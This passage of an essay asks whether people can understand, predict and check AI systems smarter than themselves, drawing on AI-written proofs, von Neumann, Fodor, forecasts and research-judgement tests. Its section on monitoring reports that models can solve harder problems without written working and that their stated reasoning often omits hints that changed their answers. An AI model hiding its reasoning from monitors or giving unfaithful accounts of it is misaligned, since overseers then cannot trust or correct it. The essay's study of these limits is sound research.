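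Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures in a model that researchers can find repeatedly and that change the model's behaviour predictably when altered, but that nobody can describe consistently. This is practical, and worth doing because people who monitor a model can only check for dangers they can specify. But a structure that nobody can describe may still be understandable. It might be a mixture of several familiar concepts, or researchers might not have found the right description yet.

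"No adequate concept" could mean that people lack the concept now or that they could never acquire it. AlphaZero's idea of provoking the pawn may have had no exact human counterpart until a grandmaster studied it. McGinn's closure requires that people could never learn the concept, so a model could contain many xeno-representations without any being closed to us. A single xeno-representation that people could never learn would refute explanatory optimism if it belonged to an algorithm that generalises. Explaining a thousand other algorithms well would make explanatory optimism more plausible but could not prove it.

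### Proofs that people can check

Mathematics allows a different kind of test, because a computer can confirm a proof is correct whether or not anyone understands it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

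The theorem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, both are sums of many products, and the only difference is that the determinant subtracts half of them. A table with 20 rows and columns has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such products. A shortcut computes its determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found a comparable one for the permanent. The new proofs show that none exists. As the number of rows $n$ increases, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$ or $n^{10}$.

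The next day, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The conjecture is about how many edges one has to walk along to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another, in any number of dimensions. Opposite corners of a cube, for example, are three edges apart. According to the conjecture, this distance is never more than some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of flat sides. The disproof has been verified in Lean. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, also appeared in November 2026.

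Mathematicians understood these three questions long before they had the answers. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) calls that theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". An expert can make this judgement from the statement alone, so it is little evidence of how well anyone understands the proofs. The proofs are only weeks old in early December 2026, and it is too soon to know how much of them mathematicians will understand.

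If Lean accepts a proof, people can be confident that the theorem is true, provided they have stated it correctly in Lean's language. Someone who understands the proof can also explain why it works. A simple test of whether someone understands a proof that VP ≠ VNP is to ask which step fails when the permanent is replaced by the determinant, and why. Some step in any correct proof must fail, because the determinant can be computed efficiently.

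Mathematicians have long cared about this difference. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. The proof was controversial, and William Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, thought this was because people also wanted to understand why the theorem was true, rather than because they doubted it.

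Checking a proof can lead to understanding it. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked other mathematicians to check one of his theorems in the proof assistant Lean, because the proof was so complicated that he was not completely sure of it. He wrote the following year that when he made the request he had not understood why the argument worked, and that the process of checking it had shown him. People could come to understand an AI-written proof in the same way, by taking it apart, simplifying it and trying it on easier cases.

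These proofs are unlikely to contain a concept that people cannot form. Lean accepts a new term only if it is defined using earlier ones, and these lead back to a few basic notions that people understand. A definition could still be too long to keep in mind, and a proof could have too many steps for any one mathematician to see how they fit together, although a group might. Mathematicians usually deal with this by finding better definitions and shorter intermediate results, which can take years. If they fail with one of these proofs, the most likely reason will be its length or organisation.

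## Whether people can build and model systems more intelligent than themselves

Mathematicians may well come to understand the AI-written proofs of November 2026, but they may not come to understand the systems that wrote them. People might want to build a system more intelligent than they are, predict what it will do, explain how it works, and check whether its answers are right. These tasks need different abilities. Farmers bred faster horses for centuries without knowing how muscles work, and someone who has never played chess can look up who won a game. If there are concepts people cannot form, this would mainly limit what they can explain and might hardly affect what they can build.

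### Building without understanding

Animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from much simpler ones. Both facts count against the idea that a product must be simpler than its maker. The mathematician John von Neumann considered an argument for that idea in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture from 1948. A machine that builds another machine would apparently have to contain a complete description of its product, as well as the parts that read the description and do the building. This is a version of the argument that people cannot make anything more complicated than themselves because they would have to understand all of it first.

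To resolve the conflict, von Neumann imagined machines floating in a reservoir of spare parts, with about a dozen kinds of part. A machine that reproduces itself could work like this:

1. Machine $A$ reads an instruction and builds whatever it describes.
2. Machine $B$ copies any instruction without interpreting it.
3. A controller $C$ first has $A$ build the new machine, then has $B$ copy the instruction, and finally puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.
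4. Together, $A$, $B$ and $C$ form a machine called $D$. An engineer writes an instruction $I_D$ that describes $D$, and puts it inside $D$.
5. $D$ now builds another $D$, with its own copy of $I_D$ inside.

This is not circular, because $I_D$ has to describe only $D$, not itself. The instruction can also describe an extra machine $F$. If a copying error changes the description of $F$, the offspring can still reproduce, but from then on they make a slightly different $F$. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* stresses that von Neumann wanted to know what machines would need to evolve, and was not looking for the simplest machine that copies itself. He concluded that machines below some minimum complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines as complex as themselves or more so.

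The machine $A$ can build things much larger than itself only because their instructions are larger too. One could therefore object that somebody still has to write the instructions, and has to understand the product to do so. Evolution is the better answer to this objection, because random changes and natural selection produced the human genome, and with it the human brain, without anyone writing the genome or understanding the brain.

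People build neural networks in a partly similar way. Programmers choose a network's general design, the examples it will learn from and a measure of its errors. A procedure then makes a huge number of small changes to the strengths of the connections, each meant to reduce the errors. The programmers understand the procedure, but they do not choose the final strengths and usually cannot say what any one of them does. For example, nobody gave AlphaZero instructions for beating a grandmaster, and its programmers could not have written them.

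Von Neumann's lecture also suggests why people might need a method like this. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of simple artificial neurons can do anything that people can describe completely and unambiguously. But von Neumann doubted that anyone could describe how people see that two shapes are alike. A description of triangles would have to include those with curved sides, those with gaps in their sides, and those that consist only of shading, and the list would keep growing. He thought the simplest description of visual similarity might be a wiring diagram of the visual part of the brain. People built machines that recognise a sketch of a triangle by training networks on examples, and they might never have built them if they had needed to write the description first.

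### Fodor on the science of general thought

In *Modularity of Mind*, Fodor was pessimistic about both studying general thought scientifically and building it. He thought scientists could study modules such as those for vision, because each uses only a limited range of information. In general thought, however, anything a person knows might matter to any question. A juror deciding whether a witness is lying might need to know about fog, train timetables or unhappy marriages. Fodor did not see how scientists could isolate part of such a system to study it, so he considered general thought a poor subject for science. He also thought artificial intelligence research aimed at general thought had stalled, which did not surprise him.

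People have since built systems that solve a very wide range of problems. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) explains that large language models first learn to predict the next piece of a text, yet become able to plan and to reason in many steps. In May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture in geometry. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as people on the test's measure of how few actions a player needs.

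Fodor was right that there was no theory of general thought, and there still isn't one. Park notes that no systematic mathematical theory explains how large networks form concepts or why some of their abilities appear suddenly. General thought may therefore still be a poor subject for science. But people have built systems that do much of it without such a theory, so even if human minds could not grasp a theory of intelligence, people could still build intelligent machines.

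Builders need some way to tell better performance from worse. In chess, the rules determine who wins. If people want a system that gives wise advice, they have to judge the advice themselves or find something else that can. A limit on what people can check could therefore also limit what they can build.

### Predicting who will win but not how

In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that people could not foresee a future shaped by minds more intelligent than their own. Chess shows which kind of prediction fails. Players have ratings, which depend on their past results. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

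$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A chess player rated 800 points above her opponent should score about 99 points in 100 games. Anyone can predict this from the ratings without knowing how to play. But nobody as weak as the lower-rated player could predict the stronger player's move in every position, because she could then make those moves herself and play just as well. If the stronger player were a chess program, she could predict its moves by running a copy, but then the copy would be choosing her moves.

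She can still predict many moves, such as an obvious recapture. If she predicts 90% of the moves in a 40-move game, she will miss about four, and one of those may decide the game. Even grandmasters failed to find most of the moves that AlphaZero chose.

From the rules of chess, we can also predict some things a stronger player cannot do. No player, however good, can checkmate an opponent when their own king is their only remaining piece. Physics and mathematics limit more intelligent systems in the same way. If VP ≠ VNP, as is widely conjectured but not proven, no system will find a short general formula for computing permanents.

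Predicting the winner also depends on knowing what the players want. If the stronger player secretly wanted to lose, the ratings would be a bad guide to the result. People can therefore expect a more intelligent system to be good at achieving its aims, but they cannot infer much about what will happen unless they know those aims. Even then, they may be unable to prepare for the particular way the system achieves them.

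Vinge's point has little to do with cognitive closure. A club player can usually understand a grandmaster's move once someone explains it, although she could not have predicted it. The same applies to any two players of unequal strength.

### Forecasts that failed

Forecasting how capable future systems will be is a different problem from working out what a particular system will do, because it depends on trends. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tried to forecast the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. These estimates imply growth over a year by factors of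 2.8 and 5.9 respectively. Two models then significantly exceeded the newer trend.

AISI also built a simulated company network as its hardest test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Similarly, ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to solve its games.

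These are only a few forecasts, and they may be unrepresentative, because tests that last as long as their designers expected get less attention. But the mistakes were all in the same direction, which is a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will be unable to do. The forecasters understood exactly what they were predicting, but they had only a short record to go on and the rate of progress changed, so their mistakes are not evidence of cognitive closure.

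### When an answer is easier to check than to find

Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If they try dividing by each prime in order, they won't find a factor until the twenty-third prime, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with longer numbers. If a 40-digit number is the product of two 20-digit primes, trying every possible divisor could take nearly $10^{20}$ divisions, while someone could check the answer on paper within a few hours. People can therefore check the work of a system that is far better than they are at finding factors.

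Some claims are much harder to check than others. Suppose a system proposes a round trip through 20 towns. Adding up 20 distances is enough to check whether the trip is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Checking that no shorter trip exists usually takes much more work, even with methods that rule out many trips at once, because there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible trips.

Proofs that a computer can check make even very difficult claims easier to verify. But Park points out that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer a badly stated question. The conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved was about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One team's automated system lacked some of the number theory it needed to translate the disproof into Lean, so it used placeholders, which Lean accepted although they proved nothing. Another team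 completed a translation, but only by assuming two deep theorems that Lean had not checked. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether those assumptions are acceptable.

Other questions have no quick test. For example, the only sure way to find out whether a research project will succeed is to do the research, and even failure may not show that the project was a bad idea.

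### How experts and models judge research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

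Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a researcher's preference between two proposals only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers were strongly confident about after the discussions. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that experts agree on these pairs 77% of the time.

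The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the pairs, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. The models also made some avoidable mistakes. Changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, which the experts had been told to ignore. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models scored 17 percentage points higher on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

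In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that neither side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion, and estimated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal. This fits the published schedule, which allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for 15 proposals. Given a week for each proposal, the experts might have agreed much more often.

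Another limitation of the experiment is that it counts an answer as correct if it matches the experts' preference, so a model that recognised a brilliant idea the experts had missed would be marked wrong. Tests like this can show that a model's judgement is as good as an expert's but not that it is better, which matters more as models improve.

One alternative is to wait and see what researchers do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals that models wrote using the literature up to 2025 with papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts also rated proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They rated the models' proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in likelihood of success, so a reader who judged proposals by their writing would overrate the models. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the worst ratings, which suggests that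 most of them were weaker. But these ratings are also predictions by people, who might undervalue an idea because it is unfamiliar.

### Answers without visible working

People who cannot tell whether an AI model's answer is right can at least read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a unique opportunity for AI safety, because the reasoning is in human language and people can check it for signs of bad intentions.

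The opportunity to monitor AI systems may be shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report on the same tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

One of these tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take the student about six minutes. (The times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the models took.)

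A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. But a model can leave out a hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures.

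None of this shows that the models use concepts people lack. A student can solve the same mathematics problems and explain the solutions. People can check the model's answers but have no record of how it reached them. People also solve many problems without being able to say how, such as recognising a face.

### Difficulty, opacity and closure

There are at least three reasons why people might fail to understand or check what a system does, and different things would help with each.

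| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Testers have two weeks to study a model and need two months | More time, computing power or people |
| Opacity | A model gives an answer, but nobody can see how it got there | A record of the reasoning, or better ways to examine the network |
| Closure | A model relies on a concept that no human could form | Nothing that leaves human minds as they are |

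People already have serious difficulty studying AI models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs have soared and that some testers say they get far less time than before to study a model's abilities. But more money and time would help with both problems, so they are not evidence of an inherent limit on what people can understand.

It is harder to tell opacity from closure, because in both cases people look at a network and cannot say what it is doing. Park discusses a case where researchers succeeded. They had trained a small network to add numbers the way people add hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The network learned to treat numbers as angles. On a clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, or 2 o'clock. The network combined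 the angles using trigonometry, with formulas such as

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y.$$

Nobody had taught the network this method. Park argues that the researchers could decode it only because they recognised the mathematics, which Joseph Fourier and others had developed long before. Someone who knew no trigonometry would have found the network baffling, but through lack of education rather than a limit on human minds. They might even have discovered some trigonometry by studying the network, since people first discovered it without one.

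Large networks may not have such a simple explanation. Von Neumann's suggestion about the visual brain could apply to them, in which case the simplest description of what a network does would be the network itself. People could then know every connection and understand each small part, but have no shorter description of the whole. This would be an implementational limit in Kukla's sense, unless the network also relied on a concept that people could not form.

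People do not need to understand everything about a system to make sensible decisions about it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone deciding whether to use an AI system should show that they can explain and reason about it, predict what it will do, challenge the case for its safety, and revise their own view. They should also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues worked through two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tested any decision-makers. They add that being unable to understand a highly advanced AI could be a good reason not to use it.

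### Dangers that people have no concept for

Closure would add a danger that difficulty and opacity do not. Pierucci and colleagues point out that people monitor models for things they can name, such as deception, manipulation or attempts to gain power. If a system had a harmful property that people could not conceive of, nobody would think to test for it. More time or a complete record of the system's reasoning would not solve this problem.

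Adding more testers might not help either. Von Neumann calculated how much three computers can gain by comparing their results. Suppose each makes an error once in $10^{10}$ operations, and a problem takes $10^{12}$ operations. One computer would make about 100 errors. If three computers compare results after every operation and accept whatever two of them agree on, the result is wrong only if two make an error at the same moment. The chance that this happens anywhere in the problem is about

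$$10^{12} \times 3 \times (10^{-10})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-8},$$

or one in 33 million. But the calculation assumes that the computers' errors are independent. If all three had the same design fault, they would agree on the wrong answer. Human testers who lacked the same concept would be in a similar position, and their agreement would make them more confident without making them right.

People can sometimes deal with a danger before they have a concept for it. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors on a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in chlorinated lime solution. The monthly death rate fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June, although Semmelweis did not know that bacteria cause infections. He could do this because everyone could see that women were dying. Even if researchers cannot describe a harmful structure in a network, they may be able to alter it and see whether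 the harm stops.

Studying a system's effects works only if people can recognise the harm and respond in time. Many women had died before Semmelweis found what helped. If a system's harmful property had no visible effects until they were irreversible, studying them would come too late. People might also fail to recognise some effects as harmful at all, which would make examples hard to give.

One reply is that AI systems could help people form the concept they lack. The AlphaZero study gives this some support, because grandmasters seem to have learned something from the program's unfamiliar ideas. This would work for concepts that people do not have yet, but under closure no teaching would be enough. A machine might still warn people about something they did not understand, as canaries once warned miners about carbon monoxide.

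Miners had good reason to trust canaries, because when a bird collapsed, people often collapsed soon after. A machine's warning about a danger people could not conceive of would be harder to test. The machine might be mistaken or have its own reasons for giving the warning, and people could check only the consequences they could understand. If it predicted those reliably, it would be reasonable to take its other warnings seriously, though people would still be relying on trust.

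### Whether machines have limits too

Fodor's argument that minds are bounded applies to artificial neural networks as well as to people. The simplest inquirer he describes has a source of hypotheses, a body of data and a way of measuring how well the hypotheses fit the data. A neural network has all three. Its design determines which combinations of connection strengths are possible, its training provides the data, and its programmers choose the measure of error. Any of the three can fail in a network, as it can in a person.

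Chomsky's argument applies to machines as well as people, but in both cases it shows only that a learner must rank hypotheses, not that it must exclude any. Rule and Piantadosi's argument also applies to both. If being Turing-universal is enough to express every concept, a suitable computer with enough memory can express every concept too.

Machines may have different limits from ours, though. Human biology changes slowly, whereas engineers can give the next network more memory, a different design or data from instruments that detect things people cannot sense. A new network might therefore learn a concept that an earlier one could not. But every network would still have some structure that limits what it can learn, so engineers could remove particular limits but not all of them.

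Some machines may also inherit our limits. Park notes that today's leading models learned from human papers, textbooks and lecture notes. A concept that no human has ever had does not appear in these texts, so a model that only imitated human writing would have little reason to form it. Models that learn by trial and error have a better chance of going beyond what people know, as AlphaZero did in chess.

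If people and machines have different limits, they might together find theories that neither could find alone. Suppose that a theory requires two concepts, $a$ and $b$, that people can form $a$ but cannot form $b$ unaided, and that a machine can form $b$ but has not come across $a$. If people could teach the machine $a$, it might find the theory. People could grasp the theory only if they could learn $b$ from the machine, and in that case $b$ was never beyond the limits of the human mind.

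A machine with different limits might also be able to show directly that a problem is too hard for human minds, which McGinn thought people could not do themselves. It would have to understand both the solution and how human minds work. People could test some of its claims by trying to learn what was supposedly beyond them, and a single success would disprove the claim being tested.
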